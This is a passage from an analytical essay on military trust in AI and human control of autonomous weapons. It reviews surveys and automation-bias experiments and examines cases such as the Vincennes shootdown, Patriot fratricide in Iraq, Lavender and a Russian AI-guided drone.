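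The survey also found a pattern similar to the officers' trust paradox. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents see dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. If so, civilians as well as officers may support a weapon because they fear what will happen if only the other side has it.

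The studies do not show whether soldiers are more willing than civilians to let machines kill, because each group answered different questions. The Australians said whether they would deploy with a robot, the American officers rated their trust and support, and the public judged what was appropriate. A person could answer each question differently about the same weapon.

### Should teachers correct distrust?

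Galliott and Wyatt want academies to build trust in autonomous systems through exercises, starting in initial officer training. They argue that if a lieutenant distrusts a robot, her platoon probably will too, and may leave it behind. Lushenko similarly warns in Brookings' *Trust but verify* that weapons can underperform when users do not trust them, for example because commanders take longer to approve targets.

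Defense One (2026) describes research on "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust automated outputs too early, which can lead to accidents. A sergeant who switches C-RAM out of automatic mode because computers make him nervous may get people on the base killed. But if a munition confuses covered lorries with launchers, a captain is right to distrust it near a road, and a course that made her more trusting would make her worse at her job.

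Average trust does not show whether an officer trusts a weapon too much or too little in a particular setting. Suppose tests show that a munition identifies 95% of targets correctly in open desert but 70% on a busy road. A cadet who guesses 80% for both is close to the overall average of 82.5%, but her guess is 15 points too low for the desert and 10 points too high for the road, where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians. A teacher should therefore ask for a separate estimate for each setting, compare it with the test results and discuss the reasons for any difference, so that the cadet's trust rises in the desert and falls on the road.

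Knowledge may raise or lower officers' trust in AI. Turunen and Keinonen read the American, Australian and Finnish studies as showing that officers trust AI more when they understand how it works. But Lushenko found that officers with more education trusted it less. These findings are compatible, because learning about AI in general can make someone cautious even if learning about a particular weapon leads them to rely on it. Neither finding shows that officers who trusted AI more made better decisions.

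The podcast offers three useful ideas for teaching people to refine their distrust of AI. Lushenko describes an exercise in which one group of War College students planned without AI, another used it to check for things they had missed, and a third used it from the start. The discussion afterwards showed how much they needed their own experience to spot bad output. Sparrow points to airlines, which have learned to train people to consider that their instruments may be wrong and to keep up the skills to check them. Adam Henschke, also a philosopher, compares questioning an AI to questioning an order, which armed forces already teach.

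The gap between support and trust calls for a different lesson, in which teachers separate the decision to buy a weapon from the decision to use it. An officer may support the purchase and still refuse to use the weapon in a particular place. The danger is that she launches it because her superiors have invested in it and everyone expects her to. A good exercise would give her a weapon that the general likes and a situation it cannot handle, then test whether she reports the problem.

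### What people say and what they do

These answers may not predict conduct under fire. Lushenko told officers what would happen, including how many civilians would die, before they rated their trust, whereas the captain had to decide without knowing that a convoy was coming. Lushenko also acknowledges that his questionnaire did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. Tired people may stick with a machine's answer because it saves them effort, or stop using the machine after a single mistake, and a survey taken at a desk gives little indication of which they would do.

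Soldiers also act under orders and in groups. An Australian cadet who says she is unwilling to deploy with a robot will probably deploy anyway if her commander tells her to. Her attitude may still affect how she uses the robot, but nobody in the survey had to choose between their doubts and their career. In the Norwegian shooting exercise, almost none of the cadets who held fire after spotting the live figures warned the others, though most would presumably have said beforehand they would give a warning.

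The answers can even change with the description of the weapon. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 American survey by Michael Horowitz, in which 48% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. Opposition fell to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than remote-controlled ones. A captain whose brigade is under rocket fire has a far stronger reason to change her mind than someone reading a questionnaire. Researchers can get somewhat closer to her decision by studying how people respond to a machine's recommendations, as Samotin (2026) did in an experiment on automation bias with 236 West Point cadets.

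## Experiments on human judgement with machine advice

In a typical experiment on machine advice, people classify a picture, see a computer's classification and then give a final answer. The researchers decide when the computer is wrong, so they can count how often it misleads people, which a survey of attitudes cannot do. Each experiment tests one or two requirements of meaningful human control (understanding, time to decide and the power to intervene). However, many participants were civilians, and none had a real weapon.

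### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias can lead a person to act wrongly or fail to act. An officer who approves an attack on a lorry because software has labelled it a launcher makes an error of commission. If she never checks a road because the software raised no alert, she makes an error of omission. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, and it is one explanation for why Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

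The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the crew rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system.

One person can easily make both mistakes. Suppose two officers each review 20 software recommendations to attack or hold fire, of which 15 are right and five are wrong.

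| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 12 | 15 |
| Rejected right advice | 3 | 0 |
| Followed wrong advice | 4 | 1 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 1 | 4 |
| **Agreed with the software** | **16 of 20** | **16 of 20** |
| **Decided correctly** | **13 of 20** | **19 of 20** |

Officer A made seven wrong decisions, two more than the software would have made alone, while Officer B made one. They overruled the software equally often, so a supervisor who counted only overrides would think them equally careful. Agreement rates are even less informative when the software is good. If it is right 98% of the time, an attentive operator and one who approves everything without looking will agree with it almost equally often.

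### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to use the shape of an aeroplane's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten more in which some of the plane's features were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify it. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion and could keep or change their answer. The suggestion came from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was correct.

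People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed an algorithm depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding.

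If that is right, a short introduction to AI could make officers more trusting at first. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. The top of the curve is also based on few respondents. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Changing an answer after AI advice can be reasonable. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice planes right, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to want help. People who got none right in the practice round later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The experiment mostly tests understanding of AI in general, but an officer also needs to know how her particular system fails.

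### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the plane against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the algorithm was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group.

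This is one of the few direct measurements of automation bias in a military group, and the difference is large, but its cause is less clear. The cadets identified 77% of the practice planes, compared with the public's 52%, and knew more about AI, but the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for both. They suggest that military training may explain it, but the difference might also come from the kind of student West Point admits. The public had also answered three years earlier, in nine countries. A comparison with new cadets who had not yet had the training would have helped isolate its effect.

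Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the description hardly affected how often the young civilians changed theirs. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. The cadets' trust was reasonable, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was right no more often than the other one. An officer who hears that a munition has passed extensive tests should ask whether any of those tests involved covered lorries.

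The reported rate of undue rejection, about 44% for cadets and 45% for the public, is hard to believe. The cadets' figure comes from 229 rejections in 516 rounds. The algorithm was right in roughly half of those rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the algorithm agreed, so there was nothing to change. The experiment therefore shows that cadets resist bad advice better than the public does, but not whether they wrongly reject good advice. It also did not test errors of omission.

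### Labels that cadets ignored

An Australian experiment more closely resembled a decision to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a gun, a camera or a phone. The cadets could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

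The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. The cadets therefore showed no clear automation bias, but the software did not clearly help them either. In one set of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, so they more often shot someone unarmed. Correct labels did not measurably reduce these mistakes, although a study of 81 people could miss a modest effect.

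Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and suspect that this made some of them ignore the labels. Since every cadet heard the warning, the experiment cannot show how much it mattered. The cadets could also see the stranger for themselves. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by contrast, participants had to sort ambiguous images into enemies and civilians before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the AI agent's feedback was random, and they trusted it too much. People may rely on a machine mainly when they cannot tell the answer by looking. That would be worrying in the case of the captain in the valley, who relied on her munition's software because she could not see the lorry.

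### Four seconds to decide

Time is the second requirement of control. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Belgian researchers Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 military cadets and officers to act as drone operators. Some scenarios had an obvious answer, while others required weighing the chance to kill enemies against the risk to civilians or infrastructure. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without a recommendation from an AI. After each decision, they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

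Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not and 60% of the difficult ones. The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but reported no such effect on how often participants attacked. Participants' average sense of responsibility fell from 75 without the AI to 69 with it, and from 73 under a 15-second limit to 71 under a four-second limit.

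These are small changes on a 200-point scale, and feeling less responsible does not make a person less responsible. Salatino and colleagues did not report how often participants followed wrong recommendations, so their results provide little evidence about automation bias. On that question, they cite a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, in which people used automated advice to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. Participants who had 12 seconds instead of 25 caught fewer of the system's mistakes. An officer can learn to check faster, but at some point the practical remedy is to give her more time.

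*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) tested people searching for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve performance when participants were alert. Fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms, though it did not change how they used the software or make them detect fewer threats with it. A commander who asks a tired operator "Are you sure?" may therefore get a misleading answer. Teaching operators about this effect would help somewhat, but adding a second, rested person would probably help more.

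### The Dutch triage experiments

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute that does much of the country's defence research, have studied how people and machines should share moral decisions. They used a simulated hospital in a pandemic. Patients arrived faster than beds became free, and participants had to send each one to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The researchers compared three ways of working:

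- **Advice:** the machine recommends a bed and the person decides.
- **Division:** the person and the machine divide the patients between them, and the person can change the division.
- **Autonomy:** the machine decides about every patient, following values the person stated beforehand, and the person can only watch.

The third arrangement resembles the captain's position after the jamming began.

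Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tried all three with seven health professionals. The machine explained its choices, for example by listing the patient features that had influenced them. Under time pressure, the professionals left many of these explanations unread. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." They still considered explanations useful when asked afterwards.

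When the machine's advice differed from their own view, many of the professionals took this as a sign to change their decision. One of them reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the researchers had built the advice from the answers of ten people with no medical expertise. Seven participants are too few to estimate how common such deference is, but the example shows that a professional can defer to a source she has misunderstood. An explanation of where the advice came from might have prevented this if the participants had had time to read it.

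A later experiment by Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared the three arrangements using 21 participants without medical training. A medical expert judged which decisions followed the ethical guidelines. Compliance was highest when participants divided the patients with the machine, second highest when it advised them, and lowest when it decided everything. Participants did not feel significantly less in control when the machine decided everything, even though they could not overrule its decisions. Asking operators whether they feel in control is therefore a poor test of whether they have control.

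Keeping the power to decide seems to have helped because people looked ahead. Some put a very sick but otherwise fit patient on the ward so that an intensive care bed would be free for someone worse off. The machine applied a simple scoring rule and could not adapt when a person's priorities changed. Current AI could plan much better, so the advantage may shrink. Van den Bosch and colleagues also tried to measure whether decisions matched participants' personal values, but found no relation under any arrangement and concluded that their method of eliciting them was probably unsuitable.

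Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested the effect of explanations on 72 participants in simulated firefighting. A robot chose which decisions to make itself and which to leave to the person, who could take any decision back. One group learned which features had most influenced the robot's choice, another learned the possible consequences of the decision, and a third received no explanation. Participants who learned the possible consequences took decisions back more often, especially when more was at stake.

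For the captain, the first kind of explanation might read "long vehicle, warm engine" and the second "if this is wrong, it may kill a family". The second is more likely to make her stop and think. That improves the outcome only if she then decides better than the machine, and the number of decisions taken back from the machine does not measure this.

### Training, procedure and pace

None of these experiments randomly assigned soldiers to a course and then tested how they handled wrong advice, so the evidence for training is indirect. The best of it is the West Point comparison, which suggests that training may reduce errors of commission on a task that people can check for themselves.

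Professional experience also helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
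|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. An instructor who only demonstrates a weapon working well may build trust as those first ten mammograms did, so cadets should see the weapon fail before they rely on it.

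A change in procedure can also help. In a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) found that participants were harder to mislead if they made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. The aircraft task at West Point used the same order, which may partly explain why the cadets did well. An army could adopt this rule without teaching anyone about AI.

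Having people decide before they see a machine's advice may protect their correct judgements but leave many of their mistakes uncorrected. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), some participants first decided whether two faces matched and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. They kept their correct answer 84% of the time when the AI was wrong, but they also kept their incorrect answer 41% of the time when the AI was right. They did not perform significantly better overall than people who saw the advice from the start.

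A course can do little about other failures. The TNO professionals already believed in the value of explanations, so they did not need a lesson on it. They needed fewer patients per minute or explanations they could take in at a glance, and several suggested pictures. Training also could not help a participant overrule a machine that could not accept an override. For a weapon, the equivalent changes would be a slower rate of attack, a clearer display, and a radio link or an automatic instruction to break off when the link fails.

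### From volunteers to trained crews

Experiments probably make some mistakes look more common than they would be in a trained crew. Most of the civilians in the aircraft task had never had to tell warplanes apart, whereas a crew practises for months with its own equipment. Crew members can also question each other, and real officers often have choices that an experiment leaves out, such as waiting, asking for another picture or sending someone to look. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, makes a similar criticism of earlier research on machines and moral choices, most of which used brief encounters and all-or-nothing dilemmas.

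The experiments may overstate how well operators would catch a real weapon's mistakes. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly field such a system. A good one might be wrong once in several hundred cases, so an operator could go for weeks without seeing a mistake and would get less practice at catching them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

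Crews also work under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and reports about Israeli targeting software have made this worry less hypothetical. A sergeant with no automation bias may still approve a bad recommendation because the rules allow him 20 seconds and his captain expects 50 approvals an hour. He would score well in an experiment that tested him alone at a laptop, without these pressures.

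## What happened when automated weapons were used in war

Crews in combat have faced the pressures that most experiments leave out. A few of their mistakes led to official inquiries, which compared what the machine had displayed with what the crew believed. The evidence for other cases comes from journalists, investigators who examined wreckage, or an officer's memory. The machines range from a radar system used by a captain who turned the firing key himself to a drone that picked its own target.

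### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with two missiles, killing 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) used the ship's data tapes, which showed that the aircraft climbed steadily after take-off and broadcast a civilian identification code the whole way.

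But the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. They also told him it was descending, 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

The F-14 report probably came from a badly designed control. To read an aircraft's code, an operator aimed a separate device at its position on the screen, but the device did not follow the aircraft as it moved. He left it aimed for almost 90 seconds near the airport, which the Iranian air force also used, and it seems to have picked up the code of a military plane on the ground. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else questioned the F-14 report.

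A petty officer then called out falling altitudes, although his own display should have shown them rising. Two Navy medical specialists suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new data to fit what they expect. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals, so he was not reckless.

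The crew had trained a good deal. The Navy had given the ship its top readiness rating, and in one exercise in the Philippines the crew had to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic. But the ship left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two exercises that normally came before deployment. Rogers had also moved his most experienced air-defence officer to a seat beside him, which left an inexperienced one in the usual post. Fogarty still judged the training adequate. *Iran Air Incident*, a Los Angeles Times report from that year, mentions a complaint by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, about the stress training of Aegis crews.

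Experience may also have misled them. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. Crews had therefore learned to expect that an aircraft they challenged would be military.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged it no threat, and some of his crew recalled recognising it as an airliner. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in the gunfight.

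The official record contradicts the account by Kahn and colleagues, in which the crew rejected a correct identification from Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied altitudes, speeds and codes, which people had to interpret. The crew therefore had no identification from Aegis to reject, and the people who mattered most did not look at the data. The habit of checking shouted reports against a screen would have helped them more than a lesson in trusting software.

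Several of the inquiry's recommendations concerned civilian air traffic, including a revision of the air routes over the Gulf. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so Fogarty asked the Navy to consider adding it. He also asked it to consider making the code reader follow the aircraft automatically. He suggested missile exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners, and called for a study of combat stress. The command in the Gulf revised its radio warnings, because the old ones had not made clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

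### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews made the opposite mistake and trusted software that was wrong. Their Patriot batteries, ground-based systems that shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

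The British board of inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but spent little time on recognising false alarms. In the second case, which Scharre describes in *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare for an incoming missile. The officer did not realise that the battery, which was in automatic mode, would fire as soon as the launchers were ready, and it did.

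The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that operators had been "trained to trust the system's software". This training suited the war they had prepared for, in which dozens of missiles might arrive at once. But in Iraq the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. None of the nine missiles caused damage, so the automation also protected people.

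The Patriot system's error rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per friendly sortie. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets. Over 41,000 friendly sorties, two mistakes is a rate of about one in 20,000.

Both figures can be true because real targets were so rare. Suppose the software wrongly classes one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile:

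1. The 41,000 friendly sorties produce about four false alarms.
2. The nine enemy missiles produce nine real alarms.
3. Of the 13 alarms, four are false, or about 31%.

In a mass attack with 500 missiles and the same number of friendly sorties, fewer than 1% of alarms would be false. Officers trained for such an attack would therefore trust the alarms far too much in Iraq, even if they understood the software perfectly. They also needed to know how many friendly aircraft were flying.

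According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow the wider air picture "have atrophied". This resembles the deskilling that Vallor fears, although these skills were technical rather than moral.

One of the faults was in the electronic system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones, which had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. Better instruction of lieutenants would not have fixed that system, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the money and resolve to repair it.

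The board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports similar advice from the Army laboratory, which also wanted the Army to reconsider how expert a Patriot crew must be. Progress was slow, and in 2013 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found training "inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements".

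### Has weak control become normal?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, think such cases reveal a wider pattern. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they studied 28 air defence systems and argued that decades of automation had already reduced many operators to a minimal role. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Armed forces automated air defence because missiles became too fast for people.
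2. Operators went from running the system to watching it. They often cannot tell why it has classified a target as it has, and they have only seconds to object.
3. Governments kept using these systems and called the arrangement human control.
4. Practice has therefore lowered the standard for what counts as appropriate control, without any public decision, and diplomats negotiating about future weapons inherit it.

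In official debates, governments often cite ship and base defences as proof that people can control autonomous weapons safely. Horowitz and Scharre also used weapons already in service as a starting point for defining control. If the operators of some of those weapons lacked real control, that starting point sets the standard too low.

One reply is that minimal human involvement may be good enough when the target is a missile and few civilians or friendly aircraft are nearby. A warship's gun on the open sea can meet these conditions, but Patriot, used in crowded skies, did not. The Vincennes case also fits the argument poorly, since people made the decision and the radar data were right.

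The Army did not treat the Patriot shootdowns as normal. Its own laboratory criticised "undisciplined automation", and *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 study from the Washington think tank CNAS, used the case to draw lessons for later weapons. An accepted norm does not usually provoke this much official criticism. But Bode and Watts can point to the testers' finding, ten years later, that crews still lacked the training for the stronger control officials had asked for.

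Bode's university in Denmark has since published a practical guide, AutoPractices, which covers human control at nine stages of a weapon's life. Education and training come at the fifth stage, after testing and before command in the field. This order makes sense because instructors can teach a weapon's limits only after those limits have been tested.

### A missile used in one war and withheld in another

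Engineers designed Britain's Brimstone missile to find and attack enemy vehicles by itself after a Tornado jet released it. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Royal Air Force commanders declined to use it in Iraq, where they faced public pressure over civilian deaths and doubted they could show that it distinguished military vehicles from civilian ones. They spent a year adding a mode in which the pilot picks the target.

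In Libya in 2011, two Tornado jets fired 22 Brimstone missiles in autonomous mode at eight military vehicles that had been shelling a desert town. Observers saw seven burning afterwards and presumed the eighth was destroyed.

Before they fired, the pilots knew they were targeting a particular convoy in the desert that had been attacking a town. Under the American definition, this might count as a semi-autonomous attack, because a person had selected the specific group and the missiles only determined which vehicle each would hit. The public account does not record how long the pilots had to decide or how they had trained for that mode.

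This is the most encouraging of the cases, because the commanders recognised a place where the weapon was unsuitable and changed it before anyone died. It also supports the Red Cross's emphasis on surroundings, since the same missile could be defensible against a column in the desert but unacceptable on an Iraqi road with taxis. Still, one successful strike does not establish how often the missile would pick the wrong vehicle. Britain has since exported Brimstone with both modes, including to Saudi Arabia, which has used it in Yemen, and buyers may not show the same restraint as British pilots.

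### Twenty seconds for a name

Lavender is software, not a weapon. The Israeli army used it to list suspected fighters in Gaza for attack, according to an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and the website Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said the software scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and, at its peak, marked about 37,000 people. They said the army had checked a sample, found about 10% of the names wrong, and approved the list anyway.

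One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources also said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. If so, people set that limit, regardless of what the software recommended.

The army denied the central claims. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently and judge each strike under the law. No court or independent inquiry has publicly resolved the dispute. The officers' accounts support each other, but outsiders cannot check the software, the sample or the orders.

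If the account is accurate, reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. At ten minutes a name, the review would have taken 30 officers the same five weeks, which a large army could have managed. Unlike a mortar round falling towards a base, these targets did not require such quick decisions.

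A system that only recommends targets still raises the question of human control. Under the American directive, Lavender would not be an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each target. But an officer who checks only whether a voice or face is male knows little more about the target than the person pressing the button in Horowitz and Scharre's closed room. Some approvals could be due to automation bias and the rest to an order to work quickly.

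ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from an American advocacy group, would set a minimum time for decisions, with exceptions for urgent defence. It argues that a human operator without "at least a few seconds to process" can become a rubber stamp. Twenty seconds would pass that test, but the minimum should depend on what the operator has to check. A few seconds may be enough to recognise a rocket launcher on a screen, but confirming that a named man belongs to an armed group requires reading evidence, which takes longer.

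At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI used in American targeting may find targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate*).

### The drone at the petrol station

Many drones in Ukraine use software only at the end of the flight. The operator picks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps following it after jamming cuts the link. These drones are semi-autonomous because a person chooses what to hit. A Russian drone that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, was apparently more autonomous.

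The drone, a cheap attack aircraft called a Molniya, exploded near a petrol station. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators directed the drone at first and an experimental AI system then handled the targeting. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside. Nvidia does not sell this computer in Russia, but resellers do, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

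The drone's software was unencrypted, and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code was still readable. This is unusually good evidence because investigators could examine what the drone was programmed to look for, whereas those in the Vincennes case had to reconstruct the crew's thoughts from testimony.

The code cannot show what the operators knew, how they had trained, or whether they cared who was at the petrol station. If they meant to terrorise a city, the drone did what they wanted. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, they might then have had meaningful control and used it to commit a crime. If they believed it would find only military vehicles, they made the same mistake as the captain, in a place where it was much more obvious. Either way, nobody could correct the software's choice once it was made,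 and Russia has announced no change as a result.

Most of the coverage of the drone relies on one New York Times investigation, so multiple articles don't amount to independent confirmation. The people who examined the wreckage had physical evidence, but they work for one side in the war.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an earlier case, a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut two years before, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Like the captain, the operators controlled the attack by choosing an area. This could be lawful if the area held only enemy troops. But "everything" includes a medic or a soldier trying to surrender, and the operators would need a reason to believe that neither was there.

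Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law, which governs human decisions, does not adequately cover such weapons. The petrol station case is not quite proof of this, because somebody decided to send a drone with experimental targeting into a city, and the duty of distinction already applies to that decision. The law would be harder to apply to a commander who had tested the weapon carefully, had good reason to trust it and was unlucky.

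El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that a Russian drone guided entirely by AI killed three Ukrainian civilians. It also notes the view that AI weapons are safer than others. These three deaths cannot refute that view, because people have also flown drones into civilians in this war. A fair test would compare how often each kind of drone kills civilians in similar places, but neither army publishes those figures.

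### A mistake without a machine

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon, uses his own mistake to argue against letting machines decide whether to fire. He recalls a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. His men had been fighting for 20 hours, climbing to 10,000 feet and taking casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking them. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, the machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire.

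They fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision himself and was responsible for it.

He had elite soldiers, air support and working radios. More training might have helped a little, but he was already among the best-prepared people who could have been there. His three sources may also have been less independent than they seemed. The intercepts led everyone to expect an enemy, and the snipers and the gunners may then have seen the same movement and interpreted it the same way. The petty officer on the Vincennes also interpreted what he saw to match what he expected.

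Ramos concludes that AI should inform such decisions but never make them in close ground combat. He accepts that software might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He would also allow autonomous weapons at high altitude or in the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. But he argues that a soldier fighting among rubble and civilians has to infer intent, and that AI matches patterns without exercising judgment.

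His story supports the advice about contradictions better than it supports the ban. The case does not show whether human judgement or a machine is safer. Humans had full control that day and judged wrongly, but an autonomous weapon that relied on the same intercepts and glimpse of movement might well have fired too, perhaps sooner.

Ramos also claims that more data and computing power cannot close the gap. AI has improved so quickly that a permanent limit needs a stronger argument than the difference between computing and judging. If a system could reliably tell a child from a man laying a bomb, that difference would matter little to the families nearby. Armies would have to test whether it can do this in smoke, against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The Patriot and the Vincennes both failed in air defense, although Ramos considers the sky the simpler environment, so his rule about surroundings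 also needs amending to say that airspace is simple only when it is nearly empty.

Only the part of his conclusion about responsibility holds up. Ramos knew what he had decided and why, and he said so within minutes. Of the purposes that Davidovic distinguishes, he met responsibility but not safety. His case supports putting a person in charge so that someone will answer for the result, but for anyone who wants fewer wounded Rangers, the question is how to arrange the decision so that bad information gets caught.

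A person had already approved the attack in most of these cases, so it helps to ask what else might have stopped it.

| Attack | Did a person approve it? | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Yes, the captain | Altitude on the large screen, or one officer checking his console |
| Patriot, Tornado | Yes, the crew | A working link to other radars, and practice with false alarms |
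| Patriot, F/A-18 | No, only the order to make launchers ready | Separate approval for each launch |
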